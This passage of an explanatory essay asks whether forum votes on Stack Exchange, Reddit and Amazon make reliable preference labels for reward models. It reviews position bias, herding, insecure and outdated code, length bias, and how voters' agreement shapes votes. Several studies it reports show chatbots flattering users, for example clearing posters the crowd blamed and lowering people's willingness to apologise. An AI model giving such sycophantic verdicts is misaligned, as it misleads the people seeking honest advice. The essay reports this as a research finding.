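This also fits the finding by Burghardt and colleagues that an answer's age and order of arrival had little independent influence once they accounted for page order and other features. Timing may matter mainly because it affects which answer gets the better position. Some training datasets try to cancel the earlier answer's advantage by using only pairs in which the later answer scored higher. But where the first people to answer are also the most expert, part of the early lead is deserved.

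### The Music Lab experiment

Ideally, we would rerun a forum's history several times and see whether the same answers won. Salganik, Dodds and Watts did something similar with music in 2006. Their website, as Stoddard describes it, let people listen to songs by unknown artists and download the ones they liked. It randomly assigned each visitor to one of several "worlds", each of which ranked the songs by its own downloads and displayed the counts. Another world listed the songs in random order without counts, so its downloads served as the measure of quality.

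The same song could be a hit in one world and relatively ignored in another. Better songs did better on average, and the very best and worst had fairly consistent results across worlds, but luck had a large influence on the rest. We would expect this if popular songs get a fixed advantage in exposure. The best songs are good enough to overcome other songs' advantage, the worst can't benefit from their own for long, and early luck decides the order of the others.

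In a later analysis of the data, Krumme and colleagues found that the download counts influenced which songs people chose to play, but not whether they downloaded a song after hearing it. In the experiment with planted votes, by contrast, readers' opinions apparently also changed. Perhaps people are more willing to follow others when it only takes an upvote than when it means downloading a song they don't like.

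Stoddard wanted to know whether real sites were as distorted as the Music Lab. He recorded the votes and positions of stories on Reddit and Hacker News every ten minutes over about two weeks in 2014. A story moves through many positions during its life, which makes it possible to estimate how many votes each position brings and how many the story itself brings. The simplest version of his model is

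$$\text{expected votes in ten minutes} = e^{\,\text{position effect} + \text{quality}}$$

Because the two terms are added in the exponent, their effects multiply. A story that is twice as appealing as another but seen by a fifth as many people will get two-fifths as many votes. A fuller version of the model also accounts for the story's age and displayed score. The model then estimates the score each story would have received if the same number of people had seen every story, with no scores displayed. He tested the method on the Music Lab data, using the random world as the benchmark, and it worked well.

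He found a large position bias on both sites, but a surprisingly strong relationship between popularity and estimated quality. The most popular stories were probably the best available. This is the main evidence that exposure and herding only partly distort scores.

"Quality" here means what the site's own users would upvote under fair conditions, so a false but appealing story can rate highly. The estimates also come from those users' votes, which may be why they look more reassuring than the results of GuessTheKarma, a picture game in which Reddit scores poorly predicted independent preferences.

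Links can also succeed by being resubmitted. Eric Gilbert, a computer scientist, reported in 2013 that Reddit users had overlooked 52% of the most popular links the first time someone submitted them. Those links became popular because people posted them again. Stoddard found that links popular elsewhere on the web tended to get more submissions, and so more chances to succeed. People rarely repost someone else's overlooked answer to the same question, so an answer that misses its first audience usually doesn't get another chance.

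### How much of a score these biases explain

The size of the bias varies by forum, and the same bias matters much more for some pairs of scores than for others. A 25% boost would raise a score of 80 to 100, which could reverse a comparison between 80 and 90 but not one between 80 and 500. Position can have a larger effect. On Hacker News, appearing on the first page raised a typical score from 5 to 35.

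Most answers have scores below 100 because so few readers vote. On the technical sites studied by Burghardt and colleagues, 22% of answers had no votes. When two answers have scores of 2 and 1, one person who upvotes whatever is at the top can decide which is labeled better, even with too few voters for herding to build up.

Position seems to matter more than visible votes where researchers have compared them directly. Dev and colleagues cite an experiment in which Hogg and Lerman paid online workers to use simulated versions of a voting site. Visible signs of other people's choices affected an item's popularity about half as much as its position or its content did. If the same holds for forums, hiding scores would remove only the smaller part of the distortion, because the order of posts would still direct readers' attention.

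These effects also vary by community. In the study of three Stack Exchange sites, gold badges had about twice as much influence on the English site as on the mathematics site, perhaps because voters find it harder to judge an answer about usage than a proof. Liu and colleagues, who developed a statistical adjustment for votes, compared the 120 largest Stack Exchange communities. Users on computing sites such as Ask Ubuntu were especially responsive to trending answers, which is apparently how the paper describes position bias. Users on the politics and philosophy sites followed the majority less often but were also sensitive to popular answers. Those on "meta" sites, where users discuss how a community should run, showed little of either tendency.

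Voters on mathematical sites agreed with the existing majority more than voters on most other sites did. Liu and colleagues attribute this to mathematics being exact and provable. If they are right, some of this apparent herding is many people recognising a correct proof. Their model is meant to adjust for the quality of each answer, but it estimates that quality from the same votes. Someone has to check the answers to determine whether voters are following earlier votes or agreeing because the answer is right.

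## Whether higher-voted answers are more accurate

Testing whether votes track accuracy requires a standard that doesn't depend on the voters. The accepted-answer tick is convenient because it is already in the data, and Burghardt and colleagues note that several earlier studies treated it as a mark of quality. But the tick itself attracts votes, so an answer can have both the tick and many votes and still be wrong. Better evidence comes from studies in which researchers checked the answers themselves or with software.

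### Insecure and unreliable code

Security offers a fairly clear standard, because researchers have drawn up lists of practices that make code unsafe. Chen, Fischer and colleagues applied such a list to Java code from Stack Overflow in *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?* (2019). They collected snippets for tasks like encrypting data or setting up protected connections, kept those that appeared at least twice in near-identical form, and labelled them by hand. They counted an answer as insecure if any of its code broke a rule on the list, for example by using too short an encryption key. This gave them 785 secure answers and 644 insecure ones.

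The insecure answers had an average score of 14, compared with 5 for the secure ones. This gap may not reflect a general preference for insecure code, because a few very popular answers can raise an average a lot. The researchers also ran a Mann–Whitney test, which compares how the answers in each group rank by score, and found no detectable difference between secure and insecure answers. The p-value was 0.97, which means that if the two groups were really alike, chance would produce a difference in ranks at least this large 97% of the time. Ranks matter more than averages here because a basic preference pair records only which answer scored higher.

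| Type of code | Share of answers that are insecure | Average score, secure | Average score, insecure | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 45% | 5 | 14 | 0.97 |
| Protected connections | 70% | 7 | 18 | 0.24 |
| Encryption with one shared key | 46% | 5 | 7 | 0.29 |
| Encryption with a public and a private key | 6% | 5 | 8 | 0.17 |
| Hash functions (digital fingerprints) | 29% | 5 | 14 | 0.26 |
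| Random numbers | 48% | 1 | 21 | 0.04 |

Only the random-number answers differ significantly, and there the insecure ones scored higher. But random-number answers make up just 2% of the sample, and five independent tests have a 23% chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.05 by luck.

Acceptance predicted whether an answer was secure no better than its score did. Of the 536 accepted answers, 45% were insecure, the same share as in the whole sample. The reputation of the user who wrote the answer was a slightly better predictor, since about a third of the answers by users with at least 20,000 reputation points were insecure.

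Votes may still be useful for judging code, because the study compared answers to different questions. Pages with insecure answers had about twice as many views as pages with secure ones, which could have raised the insecure answers' scores regardless of the code's quality. Within a single page, which is where preference pairs come from, secure answers may usually outscore insecure ones even though the overall comparison shows no difference.

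The other reason is that secure code can still be the wrong answer. The largest group of near-identical secure snippets contained 65 answers to people who had trouble logging in to Facebook from an Android app. Most of these answers were relevant but didn't solve the problem. Askers accepted only 18 of them (28%), so voters who didn't upvote the rest may well have been right.

The 32 answers in the largest insecure group show how unsafe code can win approval. They were for programmers whose software couldn't make a protected connection to a server. Normally, the software checks a certificate to confirm the server's identity and reports an error if the check fails. The suggested code accepts every certificate, which removes the error but also the protection against impostors. Askers accepted 13 of these answers (41%). One answer warned against using the code in a real product and six had comments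 about the danger, but the other 25 had no warning. According to Chen and colleagues, many users voted for this code because it was simple and got rid of the error.

Chen and colleagues cite earlier research that found insecure Stack Overflow snippets in 196,403 Android apps. That research also found that, among answers whose code had ended up in apps, secure and insecure ones had nearly the same average score, at 4.8 and 4.4.

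Most code has nothing to do with encryption, but programmers can also misuse ordinary library functions. Zhang et al. (2018), in *Are Code Examples on an Online Q&A Forum Reliable?*, used a program called Maple to look for such misuse in 217,818 Stack Overflow posts, about 150 times as many as in the security study. Around 31% contained potential misuse, such as calling functions in the wrong order or leaving out a necessary check. These mistakes can crash a program or make it hold on to resources it no longer needs, such as open files. Accepted and upvoted posts were not necessarily more reliable than others.

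The larger sample was judged by a less certain standard. A short example may leave out routine checks to make the main point clearer, and an experienced reader would add them before using the code. Some of the 31% are therefore probably good explanations that would make bad finished programs. But anyone who copies the code unchanged also copies the flaw, and a language model that learns to write code this way might reproduce it.

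### Answers that go out of date

An answer can also become inaccurate after people have voted on it. An upvote from 2010 still counts towards the score, even if the software the answer describes has since changed.

*An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) found 52,177 answers with comments containing words such as "deprecated" or "outdated". The researchers checked a sample by hand and found that three-quarters of the answers were obsolete. They then examined 669 confirmed cases to see what happened after someone pointed out the problem.

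In most cases, no one updated the answer or posted a new one. Updates came in 20.5% of cases and new answers in 6.3%, after an average of 118 days. In the larger set, 44% of the answers were marked as accepted, and the researchers found no case where the asker moved that mark to a different or updated answer.

The researchers didn't compare the scores of obsolete and current answers, so we can't tell how often an outdated answer outranks a correct one. But old answers have had longer to collect votes, and few people seem to go back and correct them, so a newer and more accurate answer starts well behind in votes.

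An answer can be obsolete without being wrong. About 64% of the confirmed cases still worked for people using older software, or had merely been overtaken by a better method. The rest were no longer valid. For the first group, accuracy depends on which version the reader has, and a single score can't reflect that.

The comments suggest that readers often notice problems that an answer's score doesn't reflect. Of the obsolete answers, 58.4% received a comment saying so within a day of being posted, so they were probably out of date from the start. The comment about obsolescence was the top-ranked one under the answer in 73.5% of cases, and a comment supplied a solution in 44.8%. Anyone who builds preference pairs from scores alone loses these corrections.

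This evidence covers only the errors that somebody noticed. To avoid this limit, Zhang and colleagues also looked at answers that mention RFCs, the numbered documents that define how the internet works. They found 10,793 answers that referred to an RFC that a newer one had replaced. Authors or editors had updated only 611 of these, or 5.7%. Some of the others may still be accurate, because a new RFC can leave most of the old one's content unchanged, but most outdated references seem to remain in the answers.

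In June 2022, Stack Overflow partly acknowledged the problem by adding a "Trending" order for answers, which gives recent votes more weight and uses the ordinary score when there are no recent votes. Stack Overflow (2022) expected this order to help most with fast-changing languages such as JavaScript and less with stable ones such as C. The site kept score as the default order.

### Whether readers notice errors

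Votes can't track accuracy unless some voters can tell a right answer from a wrong one. Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023), in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, tested this with answers from ChatGPT. They gave it 517 questions from Stack Overflow and checked its answers sentence by sentence. About 52% of the answers contained at least one error. The researchers used the free version available at the time, based on GPT-3.5, so this figure doesn't show how accurate chatbots are now, but how people reacted to the errors is still relevant.

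Twelve people with programming experience, nearly all students, took part in that half of the study. For each question, they saw ChatGPT's answer and a human one from Stack Overflow, in random order and with the same formatting. They rated both and chose the one they preferred. They could run the code and search the web, but couldn't look up the question on Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT. Each had 20 minutes and got through about five questions, or roughly two minutes per answer, so they probably took more care than most forum voters do.

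The participants failed to identify 39% of the incorrect answers. Seven of the twelve said that ChatGPT's thorough, logical and readable explanations had convinced them. Six blamed their own lack of expertise, but the researchers found no significant link between knowing the topic and spotting errors. With so few participants, the researchers could easily have missed a real link.

Even so, participants preferred the human answer 65% of the time and rated human answers 4.41 out of 5 for correctness on average, compared with 3.21 for ChatGPT's. Ten of the twelve said correctness was the main reason for their choices. A reward model trained on these comparisons would, on the whole, have learned to favour human answers, the more reliable source.

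Another result sounds much worse and has received more attention. When participants preferred ChatGPT's answer, it was wrong 77% of the time. But ChatGPT had answered five of the study's eight questions incorrectly, so people who chose its answers without regard to accuracy would have picked a wrong one about 63% of the time. Participants also made only 56 comparisons and preferred ChatGPT in about 20 of them. About 15 of those 20 answers were wrong, compared with the 12 or 13 expected if accuracy had no effect on the choice. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, and the comparison is rough because participants didn't get through all eight questions. The result doesn't show that people are drawn to false answers. It does suggest that participants weren't choosing ChatGPT specifically when it was right.

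The study has another weakness as a test of accuracy, because its standard for correctness was not completely independent of the forum. To decide whether ChatGPT was right, the researchers used documentation and tutorials but also the accepted answer on Stack Overflow. If that answer was wrong or out of date, they might have marked a correct ChatGPT answer as an error.

*An empirical study of ChatGPT-3.5 on question answering and code maintenance* (2023) reports a similar experiment in which developers preferred ChatGPT's answer to the one from Stack Overflow in 203 of 300 ratings (68%), almost the reverse of what Kabir and colleagues found. So people don't consistently prefer one source, at least with GPT-3.5. Their preference seems to depend on the questions and the people.

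The developers also rated whether ChatGPT's answer was correct. The correlation between this rating and preferring ChatGPT was only 0.26, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The ratings were the developers' own opinions, so unnoticed errors can't explain the weak correlation. Even when they believed an answer was correct, they often preferred the other one. This may be because when both answers are correct, people have to choose on other grounds, such as clarity. But the researchers also found no significant relationship between preference and the difference in correctness between the two answers.

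Neither experiment measured forum votes. Some forum voters may have used an answer for a week before voting, which would make their votes better informed than a two-minute judgement. Others may have glanced at the answer and liked its tone. The experiments show that competent readers can overlook errors and don't choose by correctness alone, but votes on a real forum could track accuracy better or worse than the judgements in the experiments did.

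### When readers can check an answer

Kabir and colleagues noticed that participants often missed errors that were hard to verify, such as those they could find only by running the code or reading long documentation. This suggests that, more generally, votes may track accuracy well when readers can easily check an answer, and badly when errors are hidden or slow to appear.

A simple model shows why checking could make such a difference. Suppose a question has one accurate answer and one inaccurate one. A share $c$ of voters test both answers and vote for the accurate one. The others go by appearances, and each has a chance $a$ of choosing correctly. The chance that a randomly chosen voter is right is then

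$$q = c + (1 - c) \times a$$

| Share of voters who check | Appearances are no guide ($a$ = 50%) | Appearances mislead a little ($a$ = 40%) | Appearances mislead badly ($a$ = 20%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| 10% | 55% | 46% | 28% |
| 20% | 60% | 52% | 36% |
| 50% | 75% | 70% | 60% |

A large crowd of independent voters will tend to favour the accurate answer if $q$ is above 50%, by the reasoning of Condorcet's jury theorem. If nobody checks, the votes follow appearances, but not many voters have to check to bring $q$ above 50% unless appearances are very misleading. More than one voter in six has to check if appearances mislead a little, as in the third column, and more than three in eight have to in the last column.

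The model overestimates the checkers, because it assumes that they always find the error. All of Kabir and colleagues' participants ran code from at least one answer, but as a group they still missed 39% of the wrong answers. In practice, the share that matters is the share of voters who check and find the error.

Readers can check some claims about a piece of code but not others, and votes should be more informative about the claims they can check. Programmers who tried the insecure connection code could see that the error message had gone, so it passed the test they cared about. They would have learned that it was unsafe only if they knew what to look for or if someone attacked their software. The byte-count snippet also passed most of its users' tests. It is therefore too simple to divide whole subjects into those where readers can check answers, such as programming, and those where they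 can't, such as history.

Some direct evidence suggests that trying an answer reveals errors. Zhang and colleagues looked at who pointed out that answers were obsolete and what evidence they gave. Askers were more likely than other users to report that the code had produced an error when they ran it, presumably because they were the ones who needed to run it. But they reported these errors in comments, and the study doesn't track whether they or anyone else also downvoted the answers.

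Medicine should be a harder case. Someone with a cold who follows worthless advice will usually recover anyway and may upvote the advice in gratitude. Bad advice about diet might do harm only years after the vote. Most readers of a history answer will never get any feedback on whether it was accurate. If the hypothesis is right, votes on these subjects should depend on what readers already believe and how convincing an answer sounds, unless enough voters are experts. The moderators of r/AskHistorians described this problem, but they were reporting their own experience and already distrusted votes.

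The security and library studies support the hypothesis's claim about hidden errors, since neither found that votes reliably identified the better code. The claim about visible errors rests mostly on common sense. None of the studies above ran competing answers to the same question through a set of tests to see whether the ones that passed had higher scores. The unusual agreement among voters on mathematics sites fits the hypothesis, but herding could also explain it.

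Comparing programming with medicine or history wouldn't show whether votes track accuracy better when answers are easy to check, because the voters would differ as well as the answers. Programmers who answer questions for a living may know more about their subject than the average reader of a health forum. A fairer test would use a single programming site and compare questions where the inaccurate answer fails as soon as someone runs it with questions where it runs normally but has a hidden flaw. For each question, experts or automated tests would identify which of two answers is accurate. If ease of checking matters, the higher-scored answer should be the accurate one much more often in the first group, even though the same community voted on both.

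## Whether votes reflect what helps readers or what pleases them

When readers can't easily check an answer, they may upvote it because it looks useful or because they enjoyed it. Researchers can partly distinguish these motives by looking at which traits win votes and by comparing voters who have different stakes in the answer.

### Length, humour and tone

Length is the best-documented of these traits. In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) collected stories from r/WritingPrompts, a subreddit where users write stories based on ideas that others post. To cancel the advantage of posting early, they paired stories written for the same idea only when the later one had more upvotes. In 65% of these pairs, the story with more upvotes was also the longer one.

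As on Stack Exchange, the longer text may also have been better. One test is whether readers care less about length when they need less information. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran a website where people put a question to two anonymous chatbots with web search and voted for the answer they preferred. Longer answers tended to win, but the estimated effect of length was less than half as large when people wanted to look up a fact. So users seem to have considered how much information they needed, though they still leaned towards longer answers to these questions.

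The evidence on humour is weaker. Fein and colleagues read 50 pairs of stories and noticed that the winners often had a surprising twist, a clever punchline or wordplay, while many losers felt dry or confusing. Grammatical errors didn't generally distinguish the losers. These were the researchers' impressions, and a joke that improves a story may only distract from an answer.

Readers don't seem to insist on a gentle tone. In *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) compared chatbots' replies to 3,027 requests for personal advice with replies from Reddit users and professional advice columnists. The humans offered emotional reassurance in 22% of cases and the chatbots in 76%. One person wanted to stop overthinking when people didn't text back. The human reply suggested remembering the times the asker hadn't been able to answer immediately, whereas OpenAI's GPT-4o began by saying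 the anxiety was understandable.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, used the same collection and described its Reddit replies as top-voted, so blunt advice can evidently get many votes. But neither team compared these replies with lower-voted ones. Perhaps most Reddit users write bluntly and voters had few gentle replies to choose from.

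### Agreement with the voter

Amazon has long asked its customers directly about helpfulness, putting the question "Was this review helpful to you?" below each review and displaying the result in a form such as "26 of 32 people". *How Opinions are Received by Online Communities* (Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Kossinets and colleagues, 2009) studied the share of voters who said yes, which, unlike a score, doesn't automatically grow as more people see a review. The researchers gathered over 4 million book reviews and focused on the million or so with at least 10 votes.

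Reviews received a larger share of "helpful" votes the closer their star rating was to the book's average. Among reviews equally far from the average, favourable ones generally received a larger share than unfavourable ones.

People with unusual opinions might also write worse reviews, which could explain this without anyone voting for opinions they shared. To rule that out, the researchers used 8,313 pairs of plagiarized reviews, which had nearly the same text but appeared under different products. One reviewer warned that *Sing 'n Learn Chinese* would cause a "skull splitting migraine headache", and the same complaint appeared under *Sing 'n Learn Korean* with the name of the language changed. Of the 30 people who voted on the Chinese version, 26 (87%) found it helpful, compared with 7 of 11 (64%) for the Korean version.

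With so few votes, the difference between those two copies could easily be luck. But when the researchers grouped the pairs by how far each copy's rating was from its product's average, every statistically significant difference favoured the copy that was closer. The text in each pair was almost identical, so the writing can't explain this.

However, the same text can be more helpful about one book than another. If someone copies a complaint about a bad book and posts it under a good one, the complaint may no longer be true, and voters would be right to mark it down.

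Books that divided their reviewers provide better evidence of voting by agreement. For these books, voters found reviews with a rating near the average less helpful than reviews clearly above or below it. If voters had treated the average as the best guide to a book's quality, they should have found the reviews near it most helpful. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues showed that this pattern would be produced by a simple model in which each voter has an opinion of the book and finds a review helpful if its rating is close enough to that opinion.

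Suppose 60% of voters would give a book five stars, 40% would give it one star, and everyone accepts a review within one star of their own rating. The average rating is 3.4, but a three-star review satisfies nobody:

| Star rating of the review | Share of voters who find it helpful |
|---|---|
| 5 | 60% |
| 4 | 60% |
| 3 | 0% |
| 2 | 40% |
| 1 | 40% |

Real voters are less rigid, and the researchers' model allows for a range of opinions within each camp. The pattern may also reflect helpfulness, since a buyer may learn more from a reviewer who clearly loved or hated a book than from a lukewarm one. Still, agreement with the reviewer probably explains some of these votes, even though Amazon asked specifically about helpfulness.

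A more obvious way to separate help from agreement is to have independent judges rate the reviews. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues cite an attempt by Liu et al. (2007), who rated 4,909 camera reviews for thoroughness and got results that differed significantly from the Amazon votes. But thoroughness isn't the same as helpfulness. A one-line review that points out a serious flaw in a camera would score badly for thoroughness, though it could save a buyer a lot of money.

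Whether readers agree with a post should affect its votes less when the post explains how to sort a list than when it reviews a book, because few people have strong feelings about sorting lists. The effect should be largest on forums about politics, religion or relationships.

### The accepted answer and the top-voted answer

Another comparison on Stack Exchange is between the answer the asker accepts and the one with the highest score. If voters reward what helps the asker, these should usually be the same answer. Burghardt and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between an answer's score and whether the asker accepted it, which seems to suggest that askers and voters want quite different things.

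But a correlation that pools answers to different questions can be this low even when the asker and the voters always agree. Suppose a popular question has an accepted answer with a score of 100 and another answer with 90, while an obscure question has an accepted answer with 2 and another with 1. The accepted answer has the higher score both times, yet the correlation across the four answers is only about 0.06, because most of the variation in scores comes from the popularity of the questions. So we can't infer from this figure how often the accepted answer is also the top-voted one.

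Voters and askers seem to agree to some extent. Even before the asker had accepted any answer, voters were more likely to choose the one the asker later accepted, so the accepted mark's influence on votes can't fully explain the agreement.

When the asker and the crowd disagree, the crowd may still be rewarding helpfulness rather than entertainment, because an answer can help later readers more than it helps the asker. The median accepted answer arrived about four and a half hours after the question, but a better one might come a year later, when the asker has stopped looking, and win votes from people who find the page through a search engine. Later readers may also prefer an answer that covers several versions of a problem, while the asker needed only one.

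### Communities reward different things

Kumar, Park and colleagues (2024), in *COMPO*, studied how much preferences vary between communities. They built more than a million preference pairs from 187 subreddits, grouped into five themes. Subreddits within a theme discuss similar subjects but have different members or rules. For example, r/AskHistorians and r/History both take questions about the past, but r/History has looser rules.

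The researchers trained some reward models on only the questions and comments, and others on the name of the subreddit as well. Then they measured how often each model gave the higher reward to the comment voters had preferred. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Theme | Accuracy without the subreddit's name | Accuracy with the name | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 66.1% | 66.2% | 0.1 |
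| Finance | 65.7% | 66.0% | 0.3 |
| Politics | 63.4% | 64.2% | 0.8 |
| History | 64.1% | 65.2% | 1.1 |
| Gender and sexuality | 63.3% | 64.5% | 1.2 |

The name helped slightly on every theme. It helped more on gender and politics than on science and finance, as we would expect if communities disagree most about values. The gain for history is less certain because that test set had only 591 questions.

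A small gain from giving a reward model the subreddit's name doesn't necessarily mean that communities have similar preferences. The model may already be able to infer the subreddit from the question, since a question about string theory probably comes from r/StringTheory. Kumar and colleagues found some support for this explanation when they trained language models to write answers for particular subreddits. Including the subreddit's name helped these models more when the question revealed less about its source.

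The researchers also gave one of these models the wrong subreddit name, then asked GPT-4 to predict which answer would get more upvotes in the real subreddit. GPT-4 chose the answer written for the wrong subreddit in 41% of politics cases and 48% of finance cases, so the right name gave a clear advantage in politics but only a slight one in finance. However, GPT-4 may have relied on stereotypes of each community.

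The evidence from human judges was somewhat more convincing. In 46.5% of comparisons they preferred the answer from a model that was given the subreddit, and in 37.1% they preferred the answer from a model that wasn't. On r/Conservative the gap was much wider, at 50.6% to 27.6%. But the judges were also predicting other people's votes, and only 58% of them used the subreddit in question at least occasionally.

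These differences between communities probably aren't mainly about accuracy, because a claim's accuracy doesn't depend on which subreddit it is posted in. They could reflect what helps each community's readers or what pleases them. Someone who hopes to retire at 40 needs different financial advice from someone with an average income and ordinary plans, so their communities should upvote different answers. But if conservatives and liberals upvote different answers about immigration, they may just be rewarding opinions they already hold.

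### When the asker is the voter

Most forum voters are bystanders, whereas Search Arena collected votes only from the people who asked the questions. Its users cast more than 12,000 votes over seven weeks in spring 2025. They saw two answers side by side, which also removed most of the difference in exposure between them.

Miroyan and colleagues wanted to know how citations affected these votes, so they added a term to the Bradley–Terry model:

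$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \text{sigmoid}\big(r_A - r_B + \beta \times (\text{citations in A} - \text{citations in B})\big)$$

$r_A$ and $r_B$ are the general strengths of the two chatbots. The researchers put the difference in citations on a standard scale and estimated $\beta$ at 0.209. If two chatbots were equally strong, the one whose answer was one unit ahead on that scale would win about 55% of the time instead of 50%.

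More citations could make an answer more helpful if they support its claims. For about 800 conversations, the researchers had a language model check whether the cited pages did so. The number of supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and the number of irrelevant ones 0.27, so users apparently liked irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones. Citations that contradicted the claim had no clear effect.

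This was a correlation, and the researchers didn't add or remove citations to test their effect. Some of the "irrelevant" pages were loosely related to the subject, so a user who wanted further reading might have found them useful. But a user who took them as proof was mistaken, and could have found out only by opening the pages.

Three experts judged 100 of the comparisons and agreed with the users 68% of the time, leaving out ties, so the users weren't voting at random. Users knew what they needed better than any bystander could, but they didn't have to act on an answer before voting. Their votes therefore measured how helpful an answer looked, and citations can make an answer look more helpful than it is.

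### When the answer is about the asker

Askers have another reason to misjudge an answer when it concerns their own behaviour. On the subreddit r/AmITheAsshole, people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Other users reply with verdicts, and researchers usually treat the top comment's verdict as the crowd's judgment.

*Social Sycophancy* describes a Reddit poster who couldn't find a bin in a park and left bags of rubbish on a tree branch. The Reddit verdict was that the poster was in the wrong, because visitors should take their rubbish home if a park has no bins. GPT-4o cleared the poster and called the intention to clean up "commendable".

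Cheng, Lee and colleagues gave 11 chatbots 2,000 posts whose authors the crowd had blamed. On average, the chatbots cleared the author in 51% of them. This figure alone doesn't show that chatbots are more lenient than the crowd, because the sample included only authors the crowd had blamed. A chatbot that gave random verdicts would also have cleared about half of them.

*Social Sycophancy* offers a fairer test, because Cheng and colleagues also included 2,000 posts whose authors the crowd had cleared. Here are the results for three of the eight chatbots, along with the average for all eight, when the chatbots had to give a one-word verdict:

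| Chatbot | Cleared an author the crowd had blamed | Blamed an author the crowd had cleared |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52% | 5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 45% | 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 18% | 47% |
| Average of all eight | 44% | 25% |

When the models disagreed with the crowd, they were usually more lenient, though Gemini was harsher. These models are old, and newer ones may behave differently.

The crowd's verdict can also be wrong. The voters are strangers who have heard one side of the story, and the top comment may be there partly because of luck or timing. Cheng and colleagues mention earlier research that found the subreddit clears people disproportionately often, while other critics consider Reddit users too harsh. But the voters have no reason to protect the poster's self-image.

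The poster does have a reason to favour approving answers. In one of the experiments by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 800 people described a conflict from their own lives to a chatbot and discussed it for eight rounds. The researchers instructed the chatbot to treat the person's actions as either justified or unjustified. People who talked to the approving version rated its answers about 9% higher in quality and were 13% more inclined to use it again. They were also more convinced that they had been right, and about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

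The experiment compared the approving chatbot with one instructed to treat the person's behaviour as morally unacceptable, whatever had happened. Some people may have marked the second chatbot down because it was unfair. The experiment shows that people prefer approval to condemnation, but not how they would rate approval against balanced advice. It also measured what people intended to do, not whether their relationships improved. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) later published an expanded version under the same title in *Science*, with three experiments and 2,405 participants, and again found that approval made people less willing to repair the conflict.

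Bystanders and askers can both mistake a pleasing answer for a helpful one, but different answers please them. Suppose someone has shouted at a sister and asks whether it was justified. Bystanders don't have to do anything if the answer is "You were wrong, and you should apologise", and they may enjoy reading it, especially if it is witty or upholds a rule they care about. The asker has to admit a fault and make an awkward phone call. "You had every right to be angry" spares the asker both, but it may annoy the bystanders.

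Forum votes on personal advice are therefore more likely to err towards harshness, or towards whatever the community believes, while users' ratings of advice about themselves are more likely to err towards flattery. The evidence for flattery is stronger. None of these studies established which advice helped, so we don't know whether voters were too harsh or by how much. The bias may run the other way on a subreddit whose members come to support one another.

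A developer who mixes data from Reddit and chatbots can't count on the two errors cancelling out, because the reward model might learn to reward bluntness on the kinds of problems people take to Reddit and flattery on the kinds they take to chatbots.

### When pleasing readers is the point

For some requests, pleasing readers and helping them are the same thing. Someone who asks for a funny story wants to enjoy it, so a vote from a reader who enjoyed it is evidence that the story met the request. Exposure and herding can still distort the score.

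This is why Fein and colleagues used r/WritingPrompts to train reward models for creative writing. They first removed pairs until the winners were, on average, no longer than the losers, so that the models couldn't succeed by favouring length. The best models trained on the remaining 43,827 pairs predicted the winner in 78% of new pairs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best general-purpose chatbot they tried, managed 73% without training on the votes. Researchers still use the 2,480 test pairs as a benchmark, for example in *EnGRICH* (2026), a paper on training reward models with human critiques.

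Predicting Reddit votes is useful only if other readers have similar tastes. To test this, Fein and colleagues had chatbots write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and used their reward model to select the best and worst for each prompt. They then showed these pairs to 46 online workers, who chose the story the model rated best 57% of the time and the one it rated worst 41% of the time. What the model had learned from Reddit therefore carried over to other readers, but the margin was small for a comparison between the top and bottom of 64 stories. Perhaps the chatbots' stories were rather alike, or the workers wanted something different from a story than Reddit's voters do.

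Even when enjoyment is the goal, it matters whose enjoyment the votes record. Fein and colleagues note that Reddit's users are disproportionately male, educated and middle-aged. A model trained to reward the twists and punchlines these users favour may score a quiet story about grief unreliably.

Personal advice is harder to classify as helpful or merely pleasing. Someone whose father has just died may need comfort more than correction, and an answer that makes them feel better has helped them. But if the same person asks whether they were wrong to skip the funeral, a comforting answer may not help.

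## Turning votes into training labels

A developer who builds preference pairs can't see why readers voted. The forum records scores, posting times and, on Stack Exchange, which answer the asker accepted. The developer needs a rule that turns these into a label.

The simplest rule labels the higher-scored answer as better. *PrefPalette* (2025) applied it to comments from 680 subreddits, taking 10,000 pairs from each, or about 6.8 million in total. The resulting labels still reflect unequal exposure, herding, position bias and luck. Other rules try to remove some of these effects, and two real pairs make the rules easier to compare.

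### Two example pairs

Both pairs come from Stanford NLP's *SHP-2* (2023), a dataset of 4.8 million comparisons from Reddit and Stack Exchange.

On the cooking subreddit r/AskCulinary, someone asked how to take apart about 10 pounds of raspberries, down to the individual seeds, because tweezers were too slow. One commenter suggested Pectinex, an enzyme that breaks down cellulose, and scored 340. Another, posting two seconds earlier, said that raspberry stains fade and hoped "she" would get some nice photos of the stains on her dress. That comment scored 166, although it didn't answer the question, which didn't mention a dress. Readers may have found it funny, or it may have referred to something elsewhere on the site.

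The other pair comes from Academia, the Stack Exchange site about university life. Someone asked what to say if an author wants to know whether they anonymously reviewed the author's paper. One answer, which scored 2, mentioned a published paper that thanked its formerly anonymous referee, and the answer concluded that the reviewer can tell the truth if they want to. Another answer, posted more than six hours later, scored 5. It told the story of Howard Percy Robertson, who refereed a paper by Einstein and apparently never told him. The story is more entertaining but not obviously more helpful. Neither answer explains how to keep the secret without lying, which the asker also wanted to know.

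### Rounded logarithms and the accepted answer

Askell and colleagues used the plain rule for Reddit but a more elaborate one for Stack Exchange. They gave each answer the value

$$\text{value} = \text{round}\big(\log_2(1 + \text{score})\big) + \begin{cases}1 & \text{if the asker accepted it}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

and gave −1 to any answer with a negative score. They then sampled two answers with different values from each question, and skipped questions where this was impossible. This produced 5.8 million training pairs.

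| Score | Value if not accepted | Value if accepted |
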